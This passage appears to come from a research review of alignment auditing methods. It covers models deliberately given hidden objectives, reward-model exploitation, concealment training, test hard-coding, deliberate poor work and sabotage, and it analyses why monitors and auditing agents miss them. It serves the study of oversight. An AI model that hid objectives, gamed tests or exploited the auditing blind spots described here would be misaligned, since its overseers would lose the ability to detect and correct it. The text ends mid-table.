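The researchers planted the personas in a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by putting a short introduction before each prompt. In it, they described a survey of people from different backgrounds and told the model to answer like someone who is, for example, "a believer in Hinduism", to speak as if the opinions were its own, and not to mention the instructions. Other personas held political positions, had academic interests, or wanted power or wealth. The researchers ran the pipeline four times for each persona, with fresh samples of prompts.

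The contexts came from the same 36 traits. When the prompts concerned the planted persona itself, the generator named it more than 99% of the time. A user who doesn't know what to look for has no such prompts, so the researchers scored only the other 35 contexts, which they call off-target. Some of these are still close to the target. Eight of the 36 traits are about gaining power, money, followers or something similar, so prompts about wanting a large following are almost direct questions about a wish for popularity.

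On average, 34.6 of the 35 off-target contexts produced a validated hypothesis, but only 65% of the contexts recovered the persona. Every run had at least one match.

### Why a validated hypothesis can miss the persona

Since 65% of 35 is about 23, about 12 validated hypotheses per run didn't name the persona. Precision against the plants was therefore about 66%, but with an FDR of 5%, a reader would expect fewer than two false hypotheses in a list of this length.

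Errors by the matching judge can't explain the whole gap. Two researchers checked the judge, and the one who disagreed with it more often did so on 14 of 60 hypotheses. Even if the judge had wrongly rejected a match in all 14 cases, it would have been wrong about 14 of the 30 rejections in the sample, and about 6 of the 12 hypotheses per run would still fail to name the persona.

The discrepancy arises because the matching judge checks whether a description names the persona, while the statistical test checks whether it helps tell the models apart. Madras and colleagues define a false discovery as the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and the null hypothesis here is that the discriminator can't use the description to tell the models apart. If the persona affects nearly every response, almost any description that touches on it will help the discriminator, and all 35 null hypotheses may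 be false. If they all are, the FDR is zero however many descriptions fail to name the persona. Switching to eBH would not remove the discrepancy, because it also controls the FDR.

According to Pope and colleagues, the hypotheses that miss the persona typically describe related but less specific traits. For the Hindu persona, "answers from a religious viewpoint" would be true and help the discriminator, but a judge told to be specific should reject it.

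Even a wrong description could pass, because it only has to fit the right model better than the other one. Suppose the hypothesis for the Hindu persona were "Model 1 answers as a neutral AI, and Model 2 answers as a Buddhist". A response about dharma fits the second description better than the first, so the discriminator would probably attribute it to the right model. For the same reason, a bundled hypothesis can pass with a false clause, since the discriminator can rely on whichever clause distinguishes the models.

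The introduction that planted the personas may also account for some of the 12. It included an instruction to speak as if the opinions were the model's own, while the unaltered model received no introduction. In Pope and colleagues' printed example, the unaltered model's answer includes a disclaimer that it is an AI without personal opinions, and the hypothesis begins with this contrast before mentioning Hinduism. A hypothesis that stated only this contrast would be true of the data and would probably be accepted for any of the 36 personas. The researchers could have controlled for this by giving the unaltered model the same introduction with a neutral persona, such as "an ordinary adult".

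The pipeline also has an optional instruction that steers later hypotheses away from themes that earlier ones have covered. Pope and colleagues do not state whether they used it in the persona test. If they did, it could have steered GPT-5 away from the persona once hypotheses from several contexts had identified it, and the 65% figure would understate how easily the generator recognises a persona.

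The AUC can give a reader of the list some help. Hypotheses that named the persona had an average within-context AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the others. This gap is too small to sort individual hypotheses, because an AUC near 0.9 estimated from 80 responses has a standard error of almost 0.04. The researchers also computed a cross-context AUC, which measures how well a hypothesis separates responses to prompts from other contexts. The averages were 0.92 for hypotheses that named the persona and 0.82 for the others. The larger gap makes sense, since the model keeps its persona across topics, while a description of its views on one topic may not help with another.

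### Which personas and contexts were hard

The generator's recovery rate varied widely across personas. The middle column of the table gives the share of off-target contexts in which the generator recovered the planted persona. The last column gives the share of other planted personas that it recovered from prompts about the row's trait.

| Trait | Recovered when planted | Other personas its prompts recovered |
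|---|---|---|
| Against LGBTQ rights | 10% | 87% |
| Against immigration | 38% | 81% |
| Abortion should be illegal | 42% | 85% |
| Wants to be more intelligent | 43% | 62% |
| Supports gun rights | 46% | 80% |
| Politically conservative | 61% | 41% |
| Wants a large following | 66% | 95% |
| Hinduism | 86% | 50% |
| Wants to influence the world | 88% | 59% |

Pope and colleagues distinguish two causes of low recovery. Some personas, such as support for gun rights, appear only when the prompt raises a relevant subject. Others, such as opposition to LGBTQ rights, are weak because the model is reluctant to adopt harmful views, and the researchers consider these unlikely to be recoverable whatever the prompts. But in their own results, the generator named the planted persona over 99% of the time when the prompts were about that persona, so at most one or two of all 144 runs failed. Opposition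 to LGBTQ rights therefore seems to be another narrow persona that appears when the prompts are relevant to it.

The 10% figure for this persona amounts to three or four contexts per run, about as many as a judge would produce by wrongly accepting a tenth of non-matching hypotheses. The claim that every run recovered its persona is therefore weakest here. This persona also provides the best evidence that the introduction itself changed the responses. Unless it yielded far fewer validated hypotheses than average, about 30 per run passed the test without naming the persona. Something other than the persona must have made the responses easy to tell apart. The instruction to voice personal opinions is a likely cause, though a cautious or evasive version of the persona could also have had this effect.

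Prompts about contentious subjects were often good at revealing other personas. One reason may be that the unaltered model answers such prompts with neutral disclaimers, so a response with any worldview stands out. In the published example, a statement about same-sex attraction drew a reply about the Vedas from the Hindu persona. The most useful prompts in a prompt bank therefore need not resemble the behaviour they reveal.

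### Behaviours that show only in some situations

Anthropic tested its own auditing systems on a harder set of planted behaviours. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 40% to 89%.

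These behaviours, which the researchers call quirks, are less visible than a religion or a political position. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* names three that the agents had trouble with: self-promotion, deliberately poor work on research tasks, and code that passes tests because the model hard-coded the expected answers. The last can appear only when the model has a programming task with tests, so opinion questions would never reveal it. This could explain much of the gap from the perfect score on personas, although the two tests also used different generators.

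A later test suggests that at least one of these failures may have come from the plant itself. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used system prompts, instructions that come before the conversation, to give Claude models ten quirks from Anthropic's earlier work. The user tells their tool, Bloom, which behaviour to look for, so it is not a hypothesis generator. It invents situations that might bring the behaviour out, plays the user's part in the conversation, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. With 50 conversations per model, it clearly separated the altered model from the unaltered one for nine of the ten quirks.

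The exception was self-promotion, which Gupta and colleagues found about as often in the unaltered model's transcripts as in the altered model's. The prompt had not created a difference, so a generator that reported none would have been right. A tester should therefore measure how often each model shows the behaviour before counting a miss against the generator.

The choice of model to play the user also mattered. One quirk makes the model peppier as the conversation goes on. When GPT-5 played the user, the average scores of the altered and unaltered models differed by only about one point, compared with about six points when other models did. The planted instruction was the same each time, so low recall on such a quirk could result from conversations that failed to bring it out, even if the hypothesis generator read them well.

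Short prompts can also plant vague preoccupations. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses instructions such as "You think about owls all the time". In one of its tests, a language model is given an answer and two candidate instructions, and has to pick the instruction that produced the answer. This is easier than naming an unknown instruction, yet according to the paper's title, such prompted classifiers miss intentions that base models, which have no chat training, can detect. The discriminator in Pope and colleagues' pipeline is also a prompted classifier, so it might reject a correct hypothesis about a faint trait.

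### What prompting makes too easy

A prompt can easily produce a strong difference that is present everywhere. The average within-context AUC in the persona test was 0.94, which is what a single clue would give if it appeared in 88% of one model's responses and none of the other's. On real changes to models, the same pipeline's validated hypotheses had average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.74.

The choice of personas made the test even easier. Pope and colleagues used only 36 of the 135 traits in their dataset because not all of them reliably show in open-ended text, so the perfect score per run applies to personas they already expected to show. The prompts also asked the model whether it would say a given statement, which invites it to reveal its persona. By contrast, Kempf and colleagues looked for a trained assumption that the user is a woman. This had little chance to appear in ordinary conversations,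 and both of their generators missed it.

Strong effects also hide a discriminator's weaknesses. Pope and colleagues tried three discriminators on real changes, but not on the personas. On a large change, a model retrained on reasoning traces, the three validated an average of 53, 53 and 45 hypotheses per prompt bank. On a subtler change, a model with ten edited facts, the averages were 29, 14 and 17. The choice of discriminator made little difference for the large change but could halve the number of findings for the subtle one. The personas were easier to detect than either change, so a good result on them is little evidence that a discriminator can handle subtle changes.

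Testers could still use prompting but weaken the difference by adding the instruction to only some of the prompts. If a persona appeared in 10% of the altered model's responses, a discriminator that relied on it alone would reach an AUC of at most 0.55. By Pope and colleagues' planning formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires 80 responses if the AUC is 0.66 and about 825 if it is 0.55. The formula assumes no tied scores, so a discriminator that gave the same score to every response without the persona would need far fewer responses.

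## Auditing games on models trained to have a hidden objective

Unlike a behaviour that depends on a prompt, one planted by training remains when the tester removes the prompt, because training changes the model's weights. Training can also give the model a single objective that explains many otherwise unrelated behaviours. Researchers study such models in auditing games, in which the investigators don't know what the trainers planted.

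### Four human teams and one hidden objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, and four teams tried to discover this objective. A reward model imitates human ratings. Developers use it to score a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

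The researchers made up 52 such mistakes, which they call biases. According to one, reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in three ways:

1. They trained it on documents, written by a language model, that describe all 52 biases as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers.
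3. They trained it never to admit why it does so. Without this training, it readily admitted that it wanted a high score.

The remaining five biases served as a test, and the model exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so this generalization is good evidence that training gave the model an objective and not just 47 habits.

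A hypothesis generator could easily find this model's habits without finding the objective behind them. "Adds chocolate to recipes" is true of the model's responses, but a strict matching judge should reject it because it doesn't name the objective.

The teams began with an open-ended investigation. Anthropic then showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and list all 52 biases. Three of the four teams did.

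The successful teams found the explanation in the training data. Anthropic varied the teams' access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data, and the one team without access to the data failed. A small part of the data described the biases. Once a team found those documents, it could read the list of biases in them or ask the model for everything it knew about biases in reward models.

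The best-performing team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the SAE features that became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, and the text that activated it most strongly came from the documents the team needed. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using the same sentence, brings up the documents equally well, so finding them did not require access to the model's internal activity. The search works because the sentence and the documents both concern AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

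SAE features did better in a harder test, in which the investigator starts from the chocolate omelette. A search by meaning then returns only recipes, but the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about reward-model biases. Anthropic switched these features on and off and found that they help cause the model to add chocolate.

Four teams are too few to show which kind of access matters most. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. The winners' method is better evidence that data access matters, because finding revealing documents was the key step for all three. The game mostly measured how well people can find a few such texts in a large collection, but Anthropic points out that a real model's problem may have no small set of documents that explains it.

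The auditing game provides little information about precision. Its only model had a hidden objective, and the teams knew that something was wrong with it, so they could not raise a false alarm by saying that the model had a problem. Precision could have been measured from the teams' lists of biases. A team that named all 52 biases and eight others would have a precision of 52/60, or 87%. But the grading, as Anthropic describes it, required a complete list and set no penalty for extra entries.

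*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) released a copy of the model and its training datasets, so outside researchers can test their methods on the same objective.

### Automated investigators

A language-model agent can play the same auditing game any number of times without remembering earlier attempts, whereas people can play it only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic gave the reward-model game to an investigator agent with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internal features. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

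Pooling runs can help even if no single run gets better. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, the probability that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is $1 - 0.87^n$, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The combining step must then select the right answer. On average, only 1.3 of ten runs would find it, so a simple majority vote would usually fail. Pooling produces more wrong hypotheses as well as more right ones, so its value depends on how well the combining step separates them.

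The 13% success rate does not show how the other 87% of runs failed. Some may have ended without an explanation and others with a confident false one, which would waste far more of a developer's time. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game. The researchers took steps to avoid overfitting, but acknowledge that the results may be unrepresentative.

A second Anthropic agent, however, was tested on unaltered models. The user names a behaviour, and the agent designs a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. The agent acts as a validator here, because it starts with the right hypothesis and only has to check it.

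The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in hundreds of parallel conversations starts without a hypothesis. It achieves this 70% recall by producing many potentially concerning transcripts, which a person must then review. A developer would need to know how many of those transcripts reveal no real problem, which recall doesn't measure.

### How AuditBench plants 14 behaviours in 56 models

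Testing on one hidden objective can't show which investigators or tools work best in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B as target models, giving each one of 14 behaviours. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives four versions of each behaviour. All the models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

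The behaviours differ in when they appear:

- Three can appear in almost any conversation: flattering the user, encouraging emotional attachment and self-promotion.
- Two grow stronger as a conversation continues: a peppy tone and a defensive concern for the dignity of inanimate objects.
- Six depend on the subject or the user. The model agrees with users' mistakes, withholds information that might lead to harm to animals, favours Russia's geopolitical interests, criticises specific AI regulations, invents citations about AI safety, or gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise.
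- Three appear in technical work. The model hard-codes the expected results of tests, writes reward functions with exploitable flaws, or puts messages about AI welfare into synthetic data.

The first way of planting a behaviour is transcript distillation, in which the researchers told another model to act out the behaviour and trained the target on 3,000 of the resulting conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they trained the target on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations where PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. The target then showed the behaviour itself when told that it was PRISM-4.

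Many of these models revealed their behaviour too easily for a useful test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of held-out prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts. They collected confessions, had a language model remove the admissions, and trained the models on the cleaned responses, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for half and KTO for the other half. KTO also learns from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, confession rates were about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for transcript-trained ones.

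The researchers then checked that each target had its intended behaviour by testing it in 50 scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out. All 56 targets showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This avoids the problem that Gupta and colleagues had with self-promotion, where the altered and unaltered models behaved alike.

The training also planted a behaviour by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for unintended behaviours. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the target continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. Almost all of these cases came from KTO models. The cause was a mistake in the KTO data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's response. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every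 experiment.

An investigator that reported the invented messages would have been right about the model but scored nothing. Even the corrected models changed in other unplanned ways. When the researchers compared three of them with the original Llama, partly by Kempf and colleagues' method, they found that the models invented facts about PRISM-4, went off topic and occasionally produced inappropriate content.

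### Success by tool and by training method

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools, and then narrows its findings to at most ten hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether any of them captures the planted behaviour, and the run succeeds if at least one does. The judge's instructions rule out vague or general observations.

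Every version of the agent can chat with the target and set its system prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the default agent and 12 versions with one additional tool each, running each version 16 times on every target. One tool, prefilling, lets the agent write the first words of the target's response. Another, user sampling, has the target write the user's next message, and a third, text completion, has it continue a piece of text outside any conversation. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results.

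| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Honesty steering shifts the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. It is one of five tools that require access to the target's internals. The best two were activation oracles (models that describe another model's internal activity in words) and a form of steering based on prefilled confessions. SAE features gave little benefit overall.

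Scaffolding changes both the number and the variety of responses the agent sees. One call can return 100 responses, which don't count towards the 25,000 tokens. An agent that chats with the target one message at a time probably sees far fewer. Giving both agents the same number of responses would show how much of the gain comes from better prompts and how much from a larger sample.

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. In the latter group, which was the hardest, nine of the 12 additional tools gave worse results than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

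Results for scaffolded text completion show that testing a tool on only one kind of target could be misleading. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since the four groups of models are equally large, the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained models. The tool may work so well on document-trained models because it asks the target to continue documents, and those models were trained on documents.

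The internal tools showed a similar pattern. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with SFT, and after KTO they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points for both kinds of model.

Tools can also differ in which behaviours they find, and an average doesn't show this. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. But it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the default agent. A developer who can run both agents would do better to combine them than to pick the one with the higher average.

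Most tools missed the models' praise for Anthropic researchers, because this behaviour depends on who the user is. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with SFT and in 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. The targets wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which the prompt bank lacked, and these led the agent to test how the model treats people from different companies.

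The researchers also describe a success for SAE features. On one model that criticises AI regulation, the default agent named the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with SAE features named it in 8 of 16. The features pointed to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. This explanation is plausible, but the numbers alone are weak evidence. If the tool had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance a little under 1% of the time. Testing 12 tools on 56 models allows 672 such comparisons, so about five could show such a gap by chance.

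This model was also among the 12 that the researchers used to develop the tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees. That development set covers six of the 14 behaviours. On the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. Chance can't explain gaps of that size, though tuning may have contributed to them. The user sampling result is more convincing for the behaviour that depends on Anthropic users, because that behaviour was not in the development set.

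### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Before running full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model read a fixed set of the tool's outputs and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, a judge who already knew the behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

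The first is that agents underuse tools or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time. Agents with prefilling often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

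A tool can also lead the agent away from a method that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which default agents almost never raised. Honesty steering caused a more serious problem, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. On document-trained models with SFT, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

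Those false confessions can also lower precision. An investigator could repeat the question and get a similar confession each time, so repetition would not expose the error. The investigator would have to check whether the unsteered model behaves as the confession claims.

Finally, an agent may have the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that hard-codes test results, the SAE features included one for the input and output formats of programming problems. Agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. For the model that becomes peppier, Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

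Recognising that an output fits a known behaviour is much easier than inferring the behaviour from the output. A test in which the judge knows the answer therefore measures whether evidence is present, while the agent's success rate also depends on whether it can interpret the evidence. Both factors also limited recall for rare differences in text.

### What ten guesses leave out

AuditBench's main score is a form of recall, so a list with one correct hypothesis and nine wrong ones scores the same as a single correct answer. If every run of the default agent submitted ten hypotheses and every successful run had exactly one match, its 35.5% success rate would correspond to a precision of only 3.6% against the planted behaviours. For the best tool, precision would be 5.8%. If every run submitted one hypothesis and the success rates stayed the same, precision would equal the success rate.

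The agent's instructions encourage it to finish with close to ten distinct candidates if the evidence supports that many, and to keep uncertain ones. A long list makes sense when a person will check the results, but a user would also want to know how often the first entry is right. A score for ranked guesses, like the one Dunlap and colleagues used for images, would measure this.

With ten attempts, the agent could also succeed by guessing. It knows that somebody planted a concerning behaviour, and flattery or agreement with users' mistakes would be an obvious guess for any chatbot. The 22.2% success rate on the hardest group suggests that guessing alone can't succeed in much more than a fifth of runs on average, but it could succeed much more often on the obvious behaviours.

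The researchers could measure this without new investigations. They could take the ten hypotheses from a run on the model that favours Russia, ask the judge whether any matches flattery, and repeat this for every other mismatched pair. The resulting match rate would reflect lucky guesses, judge errors and habits that Llama had before training. If flattery matched 40% of lists from models not trained to flatter, a 90% success rate on the flattery models would look less impressive.

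This check would not show how the agent behaves when nothing is planted. All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told so, which means "I found nothing" is never a correct answer. Measuring false alarms and the FDR of the agent's hypotheses requires a different experiment.

### Comparing the altered model with its original

The default AuditBench agent has access only to the altered model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses the same 56 models but also examines how training changed them. This setup is closer to the task of a generator that compares two models.

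One of its two methods works on the weights. Subtracting the original weights from the altered ones gives a matrix of changes, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{\text{altered}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a direction, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change along it, with the $\sigma_i$ ordered from largest to smallest. The method keeps only the first part. If training concentrated the planted behaviour there, this removes much of the other changes and leaves the behaviour clearer.

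The method did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. Like the AuditBench results, this is evidence that success on document-trained models may not carry over to models trained another way, even when the planted behaviours are the same.

The other method, adversarial decoding, works on the text a model produces. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the method amplifies the difference between the altered model's scores and those of a reference model. Suppose training raised a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%. The token would still hardly ever appear in ordinary responses, but the hundredfold increase would stand out in the comparison. The method could help find behaviours too rare to show up in a sample of responses.

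Adversarial decoding matched the gains from the first method. It also works without the original model if the investigator substitutes a reference model with a prompt about safety. This makes it more practical for outside auditors, who often cannot access an earlier version of the model.

Neither method by itself shows whether a change is harmful. Even after harmless training, the difference between the two sets of weights has a largest part, and the two models differ in some token scores. An investigator that expects a hidden behaviour might mistake a harmless change for one. A tester could measure that risk by applying both methods to a copy of Llama fine-tuned only on AuditBench's 3,000 ordinary conversations.

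### Unaltered and harmlessly trained models as controls

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a game in which two of the five models had nothing planted. The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. The two benign models were the original internal model and a version with additional training on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

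For each model, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, along with average scores and a summary report. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one and each benign model a probability below 50%. Random guessing would get all five right with probability 1 in 32.

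The benign models also produced suspicious transcripts. In one, the internal model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. The auditor looked for more examples of clear sabotage but found none. Including benign models in the game showed that a single alarming transcript can come from a model that no one trained to do harm.

Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly described the other two's sabotage in individual transcripts, but its aggregate results didn't reveal it. If ten of 2,100 transcripts each score eight points higher, for instance, the average rises by less than 0.04 points. The auditor found these cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

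The choice of control strongly affects this result. All five models had higher misalignment scores than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers point out that using the production model as the comparison would have exposed all three saboteurs. But the two benign models would also have been flagged. Flagging all five would raise recall from 1/3 to 3/3, with a precision of only 3/5. A benign model with similar training is the fairer control because it shows which oddities come from the training in general.

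Two benign models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in two attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 66%. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than models that conceal their behaviour would be, and the auditor only had to say whether a model was a saboteur, not describe an unknown behaviour.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a larger set of controls, but they gave models hidden objectives through prompts rather than training. In each of four tasks, a model worked under two conditions. In the control condition, it had only the user's task, such as booking flights for a conference. In the hidden condition, it also had a secret objective, such as booking only one airline regardless of price, and was told to keep it confidential. The researchers generated 20 transcripts per condition for each model and task, then asked the model whether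 it had a hidden objective.

An admission counts as a true positive in the hidden condition and as a false positive in the control condition. A denial in the hidden condition is a false negative. Precision and recall can therefore both be calculated from the two conditions together.

Li and colleagues tested whether training for honesty helps. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully states whether its answer was correct. Afterwards, its admissions of having a hidden objective had an average F1 of 0.98, with false positives in at most 1% of control cases. That corresponds to a recall of roughly 97% and a precision of 99%. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. Without the control cases, a model that had learned to admit to everything would have received a perfect score.

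The admissions show only that an objective exists. To measure how well questioning reveals its content, the researchers split each objective into three details and counted those that appeared in at least five of ten repeated interrogations. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. This score also measures recall, since invented details would not lower it.

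One of their other tests does count wrong answers. The researchers gave the model a harmless false objective that it could name instead of the real one. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 named it in 10% to 32% of trials. They also tried prefilling on Claude Sonnet 4 without fine-tuning it. Prefilling drew out every true detail when there was no false objective, but when there was one, Claude mentioned it in 97% to 100% of trials. An investigator who saw only the perfect recall would not know that prefilling also draws out false objectives.

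The same design would work for trained models. A tester could add harmlessly trained copies of Llama to AuditBench, tell the agent that some targets may have nothing planted, and count the hypotheses it reports for each group. However, precision would depend on the proportion of harmless models. In Li and colleagues' test, half of the transcripts came from models with a hidden objective. If only 100 of 10,000 models had one, a method with the same recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 97 of those 100, but also 99 of the 9,900 harmless models. Its precision would fall from 99% to just under 50%.

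## False discoveries measured by null comparisons and replication

A benchmark in which every model or corpus pair has a planted difference doesn't measure what a generator reports when there is nothing to find. False reports are also hard to count in pairs that do differ, because a hypothesis that doesn't match the planted difference may still be true. In the persona test by Pope and colleagues, about a third of the validated hypotheses did not name the persona, and we can't tell from the answer key how many of those were false.

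False hypotheses are common because proposers rarely return nothing. The proposer in that test writes one hypothesis for every context, even where the models don't differ, so false hypotheses reach the user unless the validator rejects them. Testers can measure how often this happens by removing every real difference, or by checking each reported difference against new data.

### Comparisons with nothing to find

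In a null comparison, both sides come from the same source, so every reported difference is false. A tester can set one up in three ways:

- **Random halves.** The tester splits one corpus at random and presents the halves as two corpora.
- **One model against itself.** The same model answers the same prompts twice. The responses differ only because the model picks its words partly at random.
- **Shuffled labels.** The tester takes responses from two different models and flips a coin for each prompt to decide which response goes on which side.

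Shuffled labels are probably the hardest of these tests, because the texts vary as much as in a real comparison. Suppose half of all responses contain a list and the proposer reads 20 responses from each side. In 15% of such samples, one side will have at least five more responses with lists than the other. Among 30 unrelated features, each as common as lists, four or five would show a gap this large, so the proposer will nearly always have something to describe.

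In a null comparison, no difference is real, so every reported difference is false. The share of false reports is 1 if the generator reports anything and 0 if it reports nothing, so the FDR is the probability that it reports anything. A generator that controls the FDR at 5% should therefore return an empty list in at least 95% of null comparisons.

A tester needs many null comparisons to confirm a low false-alarm rate. After 20 empty lists in a row, the upper end of the Wilson interval for that rate is still 16%, and lowering it to 5% takes 73 empty lists in a row. That many runs is affordable for some generators. Pope and colleagues report an average cost of about $0.09 to generate and validate a hypothesis, so 73 runs with 35 contexts each would cost about $230.

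Null comparisons can also reveal weaknesses in a generator's filters. Kempf and colleagues, for example, keep a group of differences only if at least 65% of them point to the same model. In a null comparison, each difference is equally likely to point to either side. If the differences are independent, a group of 10 would pass this filter 34% of the time, and a group of 100 less than 1% of the time. Small groups would therefore produce many false hypotheses, which only a later check on new responses could remove.

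That later check also becomes unreliable when a behaviour is rare. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the judge found harmful advice in only 17 of 500 new response pairs (3.4%), but attributed it to the right model every time. Guessing would almost never get all 17 right, but it would get 12 or more right, an accuracy of at least 70%, about 7% of the time. If a generator reported a dozen equally rare behaviours in a null comparison, at least one would probably reach 70% accuracy by chance.

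The main experiments by Pope, Kempf and their colleagues all compare models that differ, so they don't measure how often a method reports differences between identical models. Pope and colleagues claim that their pipeline does not invent differences when effects are absent, but their evidence is that it found almost nothing after an unlearning intervention, which did change the model. Dunlap and colleagues created something close to a null comparison when they swapped half the images between two sets, but they scored only whether VisDiff still reported the original difference. The unaltered models that Treutlein and colleagues included play a similar role in audits.

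A generator can also pass every null comparison and still make false reports on real data. Suppose its validator tends to mistake long responses for polite ones. In a null comparison, both sides have equally long responses, so the mistakes cancel out. But if one model writes longer responses, the validator will confirm the false hypothesis that this model is more polite. Null comparisons measure how often the generator reports differences that are due to chance, but they can't detect errors that appear only when a real difference is present.

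### Replicating each finding with 100 new queries

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured false discoveries in models that have real patterns but no answer key. They studied generators that search a single model, called the target, for patterns of behaviour. Each generator had a limited number of queries and one of five tasks:

- **Word Count:** find dishes for which the target's English recipe is shorter than its French one more than 10% of the time.
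- **Hedging:** find contested topics on which the target uses no hedging words in more than a third of its responses.
- **Cats:** find prompts that make an image model draw an unusual share of orange cats.
- **Handedness:** find activities for which an image model favours right-handed people.
- **Symmetry:** find patterns that an image model can or can't complete as a mirror image 90% of the time.

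They first tested five heuristic methods, which rely on a language model's judgement or on raw counts instead of statistical tests. The investigator agent follows the design by Sheshadri and colleagues, whose AuditBench scores did not penalise false hypotheses. The table gives the estimated FDR of each method, averaged over the text tasks and the image tasks.

| Method | How it searches | Text | Image |
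|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the target to describe its own behaviour | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Uniform probing | Spreads its queries evenly over fixed categories | 0.70 | 0.67 |
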